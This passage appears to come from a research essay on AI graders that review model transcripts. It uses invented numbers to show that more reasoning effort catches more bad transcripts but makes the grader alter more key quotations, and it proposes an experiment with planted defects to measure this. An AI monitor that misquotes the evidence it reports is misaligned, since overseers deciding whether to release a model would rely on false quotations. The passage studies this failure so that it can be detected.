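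Suppose longer reasoning helps a grader catch more bad transcripts but also makes it alter more quotations. With invented numbers, a grader at low effort catches 700 of 1,000 bad transcripts and alters the key quotation in 1% of those, or 7. At high effort it catches 900 and alters the key quotation in 5%, or 45. The extra effort finds 200 more bad transcripts but produces 38 more altered quotations. If a program checks the quotations, high effort is clearly the better choice, because an overseer can look up the 45 that fail. Without that check, someone deciding whether to release a model might rely on any of the 45 altered quotations.

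An altered quotation in the grader's explanation may do no harm if only the score matters. But the score could be wrong if the grader altered the line in its reasoning and scored the altered version. Checking the final explanation would not reveal this if the explanation didn't include the line.

Smyth and colleagues' test would be well suited to measuring both effects because it already records which lines reveal each planted defect. An experimenter could add defects that depend on a misspelt name or an unusual option, then have the same model review the files at several reasoning budgets and quote the lines that support each finding. For each budget, the experimenter would count the defects found and, separately, the quotations that replaced the odd wording with normal wording. Any defect that the model missed after opening the right file would need a closer look, since the model may have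 misread the odd wording as normal.
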